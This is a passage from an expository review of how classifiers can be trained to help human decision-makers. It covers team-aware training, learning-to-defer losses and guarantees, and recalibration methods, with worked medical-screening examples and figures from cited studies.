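| Only where they guess | 0.229 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| Mixed | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.211 |
| Only where they are already right | 0.220 | 0.412 | 0.220 |

Ordinary rules were slightly better with a person who used advice sensibly, because TeamRules had to learn from limited data when to withhold advice and sometimes made mistakes. TeamRules was much better with a person who accepted advice in the wrong cases. It gave that person no advice, which was the best it could do. On FICO, most of its benefit over ordinary rules therefore came from withholding harmful advice, and only a small part came from improving on what the person could do alone.

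These figures assume that the system has perfect information about when the person will accept. In another test, with a contradiction cost of 0.3, the system had to predict acceptance from limited observations. It still generally beat a similar method that used only the person's past decisions, as long as its predictions of acceptance were correct about 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the kind of person.

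TeamRules can't overstate confidence, because its rules recommend a label without stating a probability. But it makes another strong assumption, that the chance of someone accepting a recommendation depends on the case and the person but not on which rules the system learns.

### Weighting cases by people's own confidence

Bansal and colleagues considered keeping log-loss and giving extra weight to the cases people would accept. But in their model, acceptance depends on the classifier's confidence. Each round of training changes the confidence scores, which changes which cases people would accept and therefore the weights. They report that this approach was prone to oscillation.

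The problem disappears if acceptance depends on the person's confidence in their own answer. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes that people keep their own answer when their confidence is above some cutoff and take the model's answer when it is below. A developer can measure people's confidence before training, so the weight on each case stays fixed during training. If the cutoff varies from person to person, the best weight for a case is the probability that the person's confidence falls below the cutoff. If every cutoff between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this probability is 1 minus the confidence. A picture that people are 95% sure about gets a weight of 0.05, and one they are 50% sure about gets 0.5.

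Unlike class weights, these weights don't distort what the model's scores mean, which is an advantage. Each weight depends only on the picture, so it multiplies the penalty for every possible label by the same amount, and the score with the lowest expected loss is still the true probability. The weights do change which cases a limited model fits best.

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. Participants sorted photographs into ten categories, five for easy objects such as golf balls and parachutes and five for dog breeds. In a pilot study, 206 people classified a sample of the photographs without help. The team used the level of agreement among these participants as a stand-in for confidence and trained a network to predict it for the remaining photographs. They then trained two classifiers, one on ordinary log-loss and one on the weighted version. In the main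 experiment, 130 people each classified 18 photographs with advice from one of the two classifiers.

| Photographs | People alone (pilot) | Standard model | Weighted model | Team with standard model | Team with weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted model was less accurate on its own, but people made better decisions with it. It was worse at recognising objects, where people could ignore its mistakes, and better at telling dogs apart, where they needed help. Real people decided when to accept the model's answers, so this is the strongest evidence, among studies that train a model for team performance, that a less accurate model can be a better assistant.

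The experiment depends on the models being weak. Mahmood and colleagues stopped training once accuracy reached 65%, close to what people could manage alone, because a fully trained network would have been too accurate for people to add much. Stopping early forces a trade-off between objects and dogs that further training would reduce. In additional simulations, the weighted model kept its advantage at a range of target accuracies, but the size of the advantage varied.

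The people using the standard model were also a weak baseline. They reached 68%, compared with 73% for the model alone, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. The weighted model's team did only about two points better than the standard model alone.

### Agreeing with people and correcting them

A model that calls golf balls parachutes might lose people's trust, and they might then ignore its advice about dogs too. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build this into a model of reliance. When people are confident, they keep their own answer, as in Mahmood and colleagues' model. When they are unsure, they follow the advice with probability

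r = 1 − (share of the confident cases on which the model disagrees with them).

People's trust in a model depends on whether it agrees with them. A model that correctly contradicts them on cases they feel sure about loses as much trust as one that is wrong.

Agreeing with people can conflict with correcting them. Suppose people are right on half of the difficult cases, where they are unsure, and follow a model's advice on those cases as often as it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. Model A is right on 80% of the difficult cases but agrees with people on only 60% of the confident ones, so the team is right on 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the difficult cases. Model B is right on only 70% of the difficult cases but agrees with people on 95% of the confident ones, so the team is right on 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69%. The team does slightly better with the less accurate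 model because people follow its advice more often.

Amin and colleagues prove that as a single model approaches the one that agrees with people best, the accuracy it loses on the difficult cases for each further gain in agreement grows without limit. This happens because agreement barely improves near its maximum, while accuracy on the difficult cases keeps falling at a steady rate. The result applies only when the two aims require moving the parameters in opposite directions, which is not the case if one model can do both jobs well.

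Their solution is to train two models, one to copy people's answers on the cases where people are confident, and the other to predict the true label on the cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence at the time.

They evaluated this on the same collection of photographs as Mahmood and colleagues, but with simulated people instead of live participants. They based the simulated answers on the errors and levels of agreement in the earlier pilot study, and used their own reliance model to decide when the simulated people would follow advice. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without help.

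| Training | Model alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard log-loss | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Copying people only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Correcting people only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, more confident one advises | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The claimed gain of up to 9% over standard training comes from the two-model system. The gain is six percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%. A single model trained on team performance gained less than two points.

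Part of the six points may be unrelated to trust. Amin and colleagues stopped training each network at about human-level accuracy. Two networks trained on different kinds of photograph have more capacity than one, and together they were right 82.6% of the time, far more often than the standard model. The comparison doesn't include two networks trained without regard to people, so it can't separate the value of agreeing with people from the value of a second network.

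The live experiment also gives some reason to doubt the reliance model. In the simulation, the model trained only to correct people improved team accuracy by less than one point over the standard model. Mahmood and colleagues' weighted model, which had a similar purpose, improved accuracy by seven points with live participants. If people follow advice on dogs at the same rate whether or not it is right, the figures imply that they followed the weighted model's advice about 70% of the time and the standard model's about 60%. The reliance model predicts the reverse, because the weighted model made many more mistakes on objects.

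This calculation is rough because the figures for people working alone come from different photographs and different participants. Each person also saw only 18 photographs, and trust might fall over weeks of use. Experiments on how people rely on advice can test such assumptions more directly.

On this benchmark, the simulated team with two models was also right only 75.1% of the time, while the two models together would have been right 82.6% of the time if they had decided every case. The team did worse because people kept their own answers when they felt confident and sometimes when they didn't.

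## The case for training the system to hand cases over

People can reject good advice and follow bad advice, so a developer who trains a model to advise them has to predict how they will react. Deferral avoids this problem because the person decides alone on the cases the model hands over. The developer still needs to know how often the person would get each kind of case right, but not when the person would trust a recommendation.

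### The deferral rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. Chow's rule and its successors assign the same loss to every case that a model declines to classify. Madras and colleagues replaced this constant with the expected loss when a person decides the case. If that loss is the same for every case, the two approaches are equivalent.

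In one example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on melanomas without pigment. A rule based on the model's own uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide. When the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over more cases, including some it would probably get right.

The best rule is to defer when

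(person's expected cost of errors) + (fee for the person's time) < (model's expected cost of errors).

If every error costs 1, the system should defer when the person's accuracy minus the fee exceeds the model's highest class probability. Suppose that probability is 0.7 and the person is right on 80% of similar cases. The system should defer at a fee of 0.05 but not at 0.15. The fee covers the person's time, but it doesn't limit how many cases they receive.

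The score alone may not be enough to apply this rule. In the screening example, two groups of patients could all have a 0.60 probability of disease, so that flagging costs 0.40 per patient. If the reader never misses the disease in the first group, review costs 0.30 and is the better option. If the reader misses one sick patient in twenty in the second, review costs 0.57 and the tool should flag those patients instead. Cutoffs on the score can't separate the two groups because their scores are the same.

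Madras and colleagues tested this on criminal records, using a second neural network to simulate the decision-maker. It had information the model lacked, but the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate than the model overall. The system learned to hand over more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. At its best, the system was more accurate than either the model or the simulated decision-maker alone.

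### Adding a "defer" class

The true cost of a deferral system changes in steps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a surrogate loss that treats "defer" as one more class. The network's outputs for all the classes, including "defer", are positive and add up to 1. If the person got a training case wrong, the loss is the usual log-loss. If the person got it right, the loss is

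−log(output for the true label) − log(output for "defer").

Suppose 100 patients have identical inputs, 70 of them are sick, and the person is right about 80 of them. Training then rewards "sick" 70 times, "healthy" 30 times and "defer" 80 times, for a total of 180. The loss is lowest when each output equals its share of the rewards, so the best outputs are 70/180 ≈ 0.389 for "sick" and 80/180 ≈ 0.444 for "defer".

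| Person's accuracy | Sick | Healthy | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.389 | 0.167 | 0.444 | The person decides |
| 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | The model decides "sick" |

The extra rewards shrink all the outputs by the same factor, so the largest output still identifies the best choice.

Mozannar and Sontag also give a version for unequal costs, in which the reward for each action is the cost of the worst action on that case minus the cost of the action taken. In the screening example with a perfect reader, clearing a sick patient costs 9, flagging costs nothing and review costs 0.3, so the rewards for clearing, flagging and review are 0, 9 and 8.7. For a healthy patient, they are 1, 0 and 0.7. The average rewards determine the best outputs.

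| Probability of disease | Clear | Flag | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.43 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.44 | Review |

This agrees with the lower edge of the review region at 0.033. As with other losses that include costs, changing the cost of review would require retraining the network.

### Estimates of accuracy above 100%

In the version with equal costs, a "defer" output of s also gives an estimate of the person's accuracy, s/(1 − s). For the first row of the earlier table, this is 0.444/0.556 = 0.8. The output should be 0.5 for a person who is always right, but the network can produce higher values, and an output of 0.6 would imply an impossible accuracy of 150%.

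Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this happens often. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped the estimates at 1, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

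An impossible estimate can still lead to the right decision, since the system only compares outputs. But it is a problem if a hospital wants to know how risky a deferred case is or to change the fee after training. With reliable estimates of 0.8 for the person and 0.7 for the model, the hospital could apply any new fee by subtraction.

Verma and Nalisnick's solution is one-vs-all training, in which each output is trained on a separate yes-or-no question. There is one question for each class, such as whether the picture shows a cat, and another for whether the person would be right. The last output estimates the person's accuracy directly and can't exceed 1. This method reduced the average gap to 3.01 points, but the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

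They also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, using a second network, which was right 74% of the time, to simulate the expert. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and actual errors was 8.0, compared with 26.7 for the original loss. On skin lesions, galaxies and offensive tweets, the one-vs-all systems were about as accurate as the best alternatives, or more accurate.

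### Joint training or a separate router

A developer can also add deferral after training a classifier on log-loss as usual. They train a second model to predict the probability that the person will be right, then hand over the cases where the person seems more likely than the classifier to be right. This is ex post adjustment with one extra probability. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls this kind of two-stage training crucial for many applications.

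Joint training can do better when the classifier can't be accurate everywhere. Suppose half of all cases are routine and half unusual, and the person is right on 95% of the routine ones and 60% of the unusual ones. The developer can choose between two classifiers.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | Classifier alone | Person takes routine cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% |
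| Classifier B | 70% | 85% | 77.5% | 90% |

A developer who trains the classifier separately would choose A, but B is better for the combined system if the person's time is free.

Mozannar and Sontag tested a problem of this kind with linear models on 200 simulated datasets. Their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, but only after they changed the loss so that the classifier got no reward for correct answers on cases the person also got right. Their original loss did no better than separate training, although only that loss has a theoretical guarantee.

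On CIFAR-10, with large neural networks and simulated experts, the original loss improved accuracy by only about one point on average. The gain was larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy and separate training reached 62.3%. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gap to the separate method having to train two networks on the same small dataset.

In *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar used recorded answers from real people. During training, their system mixes the person's answer and the model's prediction in proportions q and 1 − q, then measures the loss of the mixture and adds q times the fee. When q is close to 1, the model's prediction hardly affects the loss, so the model can specialise in the cases it will keep.

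The experiments with joint training covered two tasks, classifying galaxies and finding breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total of errors and fees compared with separate training, averaged over fees from 0 to 0.2. These models estimate the value of the person's answer before deciding whether to ask for it.

| Task | Model | Equal error costs | A miss costs double |
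|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | Not tested |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | Not tested |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | Not tested |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 1.7% |

The smallest models gained the most, as one would expect if joint training works by changing which errors a limited model makes. Unequal costs also increased the gain, though often only slightly. The comparison may favour joint training somewhat, because Wilder and colleagues trained each joint model with several weights on the fee and reported the best version for each fee.

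### A test with pathologists' answers

The lymph-node data came from CAMELYON16, a competition to detect whether breast cancer had spread. A panel of pathologists read 127 slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time provided the true labels. Wilder and colleagues drew the human answer for each slide from the panel's responses.

More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that contained 10% of the slides and could be identified from two features of the images. In this region, the separately trained model was wrong 29% of the time, while the jointly trained model made no mistakes. The jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one in another region, where the pathologists were almost always right. Joint training reduced the overall cost by about 2%.

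This result comes from a region of only about 13 slides, so the improvement from 29% to zero amounts to about four slides. Some of the lymph-node differences among the models in the table were not statistically significant, and with doubled miss costs, even the largest difference reached only p < 0.15.

Wilder and colleagues also tested a simpler design that learns when to defer without estimating the value of the person's answer. Joint training reduced its cost by up to 20% with one layer. With two layers and 50 units, joint training made no difference when all errors counted equally but reduced the cost by up to 10% when misses counted double. The differences for this design were statistically significant.

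This is better evidence than a simulation with an invented expert, but it isn't a trial of deferral in practice. The pathologists had already read every slide, and nobody tested how they would perform if the software sent them only some.

### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it leads to the best deferral rule given unlimited data and a model that can take any form. The one-vs-all loss is also consistent.

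Checking for consistency helps rule out losses that optimise for the wrong target. Mozannar and Sontag showed that an extension of Madras and colleagues' loss to many classes is not consistent, and in their CIFAR-10 test, a system trained with it learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so handing cases over offered no benefit in training. Overfitting therefore contributed to the failure, along with the inconsistency.

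But consistency doesn't show that joint training is better than separate training, because separate training is also consistent, as Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge. Both methods reach the best rule with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, and the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where they differ. Consistency also doesn't ensure that a real network's estimates of human accuracy are valid, and it assumes that the person will perform as they did in the training records.

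Newer guarantees deal with limited models. If some linear classifier and linear router together make no errors, then ideally minimising the surrogate over linear models would find such a pair. This property is called realisable H-consistency, where H is the set of models the developer can train. Mao reports that neither the original "defer" loss nor the one-vs-all loss has it.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) constructed losses that do, including for systems with several experts. Their proof for several experts needs a penalty with an upper limit, which rules out the logarithm. They also proved a guarantee that bounds the extra cost of the system's decisions for a given set of models. In the joint setting, they proved this only for a penalty of 1 minus the output. For ordinary classification, this penalty is the absolute difference between score and label, which isn't a proper scoring rule. A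 developer may therefore have to choose between a guarantee for a given set of models and outputs that work as probabilities.

Realisability is also rare in practice, because it requires the person to be right on every case they receive and the model to be right on all the others. Mao and colleagues prove further bounds under weaker conditions, but these include terms that depend on the chosen set of models and don't always vanish.

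These guarantees apply to the total cost, not to how it is divided among groups. Mozannar and Sontag trained a system to detect offensive tweets and measured the gap in false alarms between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert. When they combined the two by separate training, the gap rose to 0.449. Their joint method did not significantly reduce the gap compared with separate training.

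### Several experts

A hospital may have several doctors who could take a case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious extension, adding a "defer" output for each doctor, makes training harder. If the person in the earlier example has three colleagues who always give the same answers as that person, the 100 patients produce 420 rewards instead of 180. The best output for "sick" falls from 0.389 to 0.167, and each "defer" output is 0.190. Deferring is still the right decision, but the gap between a "defer" output and the "sick" output falls from 0.056 to 0.024.

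Cases that many experts get right also have too much influence on training. If six of eight experts are right about a case, it counts seven times as much as it would under ordinary log-loss. These are often easy cases, where the choice of who decides matters least. An earlier solution rewards only the correct expert with the highest output, but this lowers the outputs of the other correct experts. A specialist who starts with a slightly lower output may then never receive any cases.

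Montreuil and colleagues propose a decoupled surrogate with one set of outputs for the classes, which add up to 1, and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert's accuracy. They report that it was the only method they tested that remained stable as they added experts, and that it outperformed the classifier used alone on all three real datasets.

This solution weakens the original reason for joint training. A correct answer from the classifier lowers the loss by the same amount whether or not an expert could have handled the case, so the loss does not directly train a small model to specialise in cases that people get wrong. In effect, the system learns two sets of probabilities and compares them afterwards, much as ex post adjustment does.

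### Giving the expert more information

When a system defers a case, it can also choose what information the expert receives. For example, a fraud system might pay for extra details about a transaction before passing it on. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes the best rule. For each expert, the system finds the information source that gives the lowest expected cost, including the option of buying nothing. It then adds each expert's fee and chooses the cheapest combination of expert and information.

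Multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information can lead the system to choose the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information. Under one common form of the product loss, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two costs, and the system chooses the expert with the lower score. The first expert scores 0.60 because the 0.90 cost counts even though nobody would choose that option. The second scores 0.40, so the system chooses the second.

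Training data is another problem, because buying every source for every training case may cost too much. The answers of experts without extra information are always available, so Montreuil and colleagues pick one of these experts as a reference. Every record then helps to estimate at least the reference's accuracy. They also learn how often another option fails when the reference succeeds and when the reference fails. If the reference fails 20% of the time, and the other option has an error rate of 10% when the reference succeeds and 60% when the reference fails, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%.

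When every source was available in training, this method had the lowest average loss on two datasets at every fee the researchers tested. These figures may be slightly optimistic because they come from development data, which the researchers also used to choose the reference expert.

### Scarce records of human decisions

All these methods need cases with both a true label and a person's own answer. Such cases are much rarer than labelled cases. CAMELYON16 had panel answers for 127 slides. Wilder and colleagues had another 270 slides without panel answers, which they could use only to pretrain the model.

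The number of mistakes in the person's recorded answers matters as well as the number of answers. Mozannar and Sontag's bound on the error of a learned deferral system depends partly on how many mistakes the person made. If an expert is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers contain only about 50 mistakes.

One solution is to predict the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 pictures. They drew one label for each picture to simulate an average person, who was right about 95.2% of the time. They used 5,000 of these pictures to train a model that predicts human mistakes, then applied it to 50,000 other pictures without human labels. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate training. It classified about half the pictures without human help, with 99.2% accuracy.

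The system only has to predict whether the person would be right, not which wrong answer they would give, so the prediction is fairly simple. Madras and colleagues also suggest pooling records from many people, because people tend to make similar mistakes. But a system that relies on pooled records can send a case to someone who is unusually bad at that kind of case.

### When the person's accuracy changes

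A more serious objection is that deferral changes the work people do. If the software keeps the easy cases, a doctor who used to see a mixture will see mostly difficult ones. The doctor's average accuracy will fall, but this alone is not a problem. If the doctor is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, a good system already uses the 60% figure when choosing whether to hand over an unusual case.

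The problem arises if a reviewer's accuracy changes on the same kind of case, for example because a day of difficult cases is more tiring. Suppose a doctor was right on 80% of some group of cases in the old records, but is right on only 65% after deferral begins. With no fee, the system will keep handing over cases from this group when the model's highest probability is between 0.65 and 0.80, although the model would now be right more often than the doctor. Nobody can detect the drop from the old records, because the doctor was seeing all the cases when making those decisions.

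In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) designed a system that keeps learning while people's availability and accuracy change. It receives feedback only on whether the chosen decision-maker was right. They prove that, under certain conditions, its average extra cost compared with the best fixed linear rule shrinks towards zero. In general, the bound on this average falls with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

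To keep learning about options it doesn't normally choose, the system sometimes picks a label or an available expert at random. That may be acceptable for sorting pictures, but a hospital couldn't give patients random diagnoses. The proof assumes that changes in human accuracy don't depend on the system's random choices. It covers a doctor who gets tired at the end of every shift, but not one who gets tired because the system has just sent them twenty difficult cases.

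A safer way to collect new evidence would be to send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the software would normally decide. This would take extra reviewing time, but it would also give reviewers some easier cases again. If someone can establish the true labels, researchers could use the sample and the outcomes of deferred cases to measure how accurate reviewers are under the new arrangement.

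## The case for correcting the probabilities people see

In the fifth remedy, the developer leaves training unchanged and adjusts the trained classifier's scores until they match observed frequencies. The person then decides what to do. This requires no records of how well people decide and no model of how they react to advice. Autor and colleagues list this kind of recalibration among the post-processing steps that can follow training.

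### Costs the designer never knew

The best reason to display an accurate probability is that the person reviewing it may know things the designer did not. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 0.1, so the standard advice would be to clear a patient with a score of 0.06. But suppose the patient has just had a transplant, which the designer may not have considered, and the doctor judges that missing the disease would be 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for this patient is 1/31, or about 0.03, so the doctor should act.

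The doctor may also have evidence that the tool lacks. If the patient has a symptom that is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, the doctor can multiply the odds by three, which raises the probability from 0.06 to 0.16. This works only if the displayed number is a real probability. Class weights of 9 to 1 would have turned the 0.06 into 0.36, and the same symptom would then have raised it to 0.63. The symptom must also add information beyond what the tool used. If the tool has already used the X-ray, a doctor who raises the odds again because of a shadow on it counts the same evidence twice.

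### Why networks trained on log-loss need correcting

A network trained on log-loss can need its probabilities corrected. The expected loss over all possible cases is lowest when the score equals the true probability, but training lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples, which a large network can nearly memorize. Once every training case is on the right side of 0.5, making all the scores more extreme always lowers the training loss further.

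Suppose 80% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray are sick. A network that has memorised its training labels may give new patients of this kind a score of 0.999. The average log-loss on these patients is then 1.38, compared with 0.50 for a score of 0.8, although both scores lead to the same decision at a threshold of 0.5. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this pattern in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where a network's accuracy on new images kept improving late in training while its log-loss on those images got worse.

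Their preferred correction is called temperature scaling:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Divide the log-odds of every score by a single number T, the temperature. With more than two classes, divide the network's raw outputs before converting them to probabilities.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log-loss on the cases set aside.
4. Use the same T for every new case.

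Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.91 and a score of 0.01 to 0.09, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. The patients stay in the same order and no decision changes at a threshold of 0.5, but decisions at other thresholds can change. At a threshold of 0.05, for example, the tool would no longer clear the patient whose score rose from 0.01 to 0.09. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about 1.

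Scores that are too high for everyone, such as those of the ovarian tumour models trained on rebalanced data, need a constant added to their log-odds. A single temperature can't do this because it only multiplies the log-odds. Platt scaling, a common method, fits both a multiplier and a constant.

Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. The usual algorithm sorts the set-aside cases by score and uses each case's label as its first estimate. Wherever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the estimates never decrease as the score rises. With seven patients, it might produce these corrections.

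| Original score | True label | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Healthy | 0 |
| 0.2 | Sick | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | Healthy | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | Healthy | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | Sick | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | Healthy | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | Sick | 1 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same algorithm to draw reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against scores. Its advantage for this purpose is that the analyst doesn't have to choose any settings.

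Seven cases are far too few for a reliable correction, as the corrected scores of 0 and 1 show. Sood (2025) points out in *Calibration Where It Counts* that isotonic regression can also give distinct scores the same probability over wide ranges, a problem that can remain with more data. In the table, the scores from 0.2 to 0.4 all become 0.33, so a doctor with time for only one of these patients can't tell whom to see first. Sood recommends choosing and tuning the correction by its effect on decision costs, improving the probabilities where they change decisions and keeping them distinct where the difference between patients matters.

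### A calibrated tool that is useless

Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients are sick, with a rate of 2% in one half and 18% in the other. A tool that gives everyone a score of 0.10 is calibrated, but it doesn't show which patients are at higher risk.

To separate calibration from the ability to tell patients apart, Dimitriadis and colleagues split a tool's average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

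Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which for squared error is 0.09 in this clinic. Discrimination is how much a tool could improve on that forecast after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much worse the tool scores without recalibration. The last column of the table gives the decision cost per patient when a perfect reader can review a case at a cost of 0.3, a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1.

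| Scores for the two halves | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Squared error | Decision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 and 0.18 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.138 | 0.30 |

The first tool sends everyone to the reader, as the clinic would have done without it. The third has the worst squared error and also sends everyone to the reader, but recalibration would turn it into the second tool, which safely spares half the patients a review. Recalibration cannot help the first tool, because its scores do not distinguish patients who need a review from those who don't. A developer should therefore choose a model for its discrimination and calibrate it afterwards.

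A developer who doesn't know the users' costs can compare tools with a Murphy diagram, which plots each tool's average decision cost at every threshold. If one tool's curve is lower throughout, users should prefer that tool whatever their costs. The solar flare forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a lower curve than the Korean agency's at every threshold.

### Guarantees for users with unknown costs

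No finite set of cases can make a score perfectly calibrated, so researchers have asked how much calibration users need. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define decision calibration for a chosen set of users, each with their own costs. For every user in the set, the average cost calculated from the scores must equal the actual average cost, both under the user's own best decision rule and under the rules that are best for the other users.

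Decision calibration guarantees that each user can work out a rule's decision costs before seeing any true labels. It also guarantees that they can't lower their costs by using a rule designed for another user whose costs are in the set.

The guarantees don't extend to users outside the set. Suppose two equal groups of patients have scores of 0.02 and 0.06, but 4% of each group are sick. A clinic with a threshold of 0.1 clears everyone. Its expected and actual costs are both 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 per patient, so the scores are decision-calibrated for this clinic although neither score is correct. A second clinic has a perfect reader and clears only patients with scores below 0.033. It clears the first group at an actual cost of 0.36 per patient, which is more than the 0.30 that review would have cost.

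When there are two labels and the set includes every possible threshold, decision calibration is the same as ordinary calibration. It is most useful when there are many classes, because the number of cases needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration needs far fewer cases when users have a limited choice of actions.

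Other researchers measure how far scores are from calibration and calculate how much loss a given error could cause. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average absolute gap between a score and the frequency of positive cases at that score. A user takes the wrong action on a group of cases only if the score and the frequency are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then the sum of the two costs, here 9 + 1 = 10, times the distance from the frequency to the threshold, which is never more than the gap. So if the expected calibration error is 0.01, reinterpreting the scores could save this clinic at most 0.10 per patient.

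This bound can be very loose. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are all 0.05 too high, the expected calibration error is 0.05. But at any given threshold, the error changes the user's decision only on the 5% of cases scored just above it. If the costs of a false positive and a false negative add up to 1, the user loses about 0.001 per case on average. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks*, therefore measure calibration error by the most that any user with payoffs in a fixed range could gain from recalibrating.

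Expected calibration error is also difficult to estimate. When almost every case has its own score, the analyst has to group scores into bins, and the estimate depends on the bins chosen. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative, cutoff calibration error, in *Can a Calibration Metric Be Both Testable and Actionable?*. To calculate it, the analyst adds up the differences between labels and scores within a range of scores, divides by the total number of cases, and takes the largest result for any range. A developer can estimate this from ordinary data. If it is 0.01, the clinic couldn't save more than 0.10 per patient by moving its cutoff. This guarantee is narrower because it doesn't cover every reinterpretation of the scores, but moving the cutoff is the change a clinic is most likely to consider.

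### When a calibrated score misleads a careful user

These guarantees apply to someone who acts on the score alone. Doctors also have their own opinion of the patient, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that even a perfectly calibrated score can then lead a rational person to make poor decisions. A rational person here is someone who never becomes less inclined to act when the score or their own confidence rises.

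Suppose old scars raise a tool's score for lung disease, and the doctor can recognise scars. The table shows how many patients actually have the disease in each of four equally large groups.

| Tool's score | Doctor thinks disease unlikely | Doctor thinks disease likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 5% | 75% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated, and the doctor's opinion is also informative. With a threshold of 0.1, the best policy is to clear only the patients with a score of 0.40 whom the doctor thinks healthy, which gives an average cost of 0.575. But this means acting on a patient with a score of 0.20 and clearing an otherwise similar one with a score of 0.40. A doctor who treats a higher score as a stronger reason to act can't follow that policy, and the best policy they can follow has an average cost of 0.70.

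Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the true probability never falls when the score and the person's own confidence both stay the same or rise. They prove that an aligned score always allows a rational person to make the best decisions. If the score is only approximately aligned, their bound on the extra cost is proportional to the misalignment, with a multiplier of 10.5 for a miss cost of 9 and a false-alarm cost of 1.

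The developer aligns a score by recalibrating it separately for each level of the person's confidence, a procedure called multicalibration. In the example, the tool would display 0.15, 0.25, 0.05 or 0.75. The doctor therefore has to record an opinion before seeing the number, which adds a step to every case. The developer also needs enough past cases at every level of confidence.

### Tests of alignment

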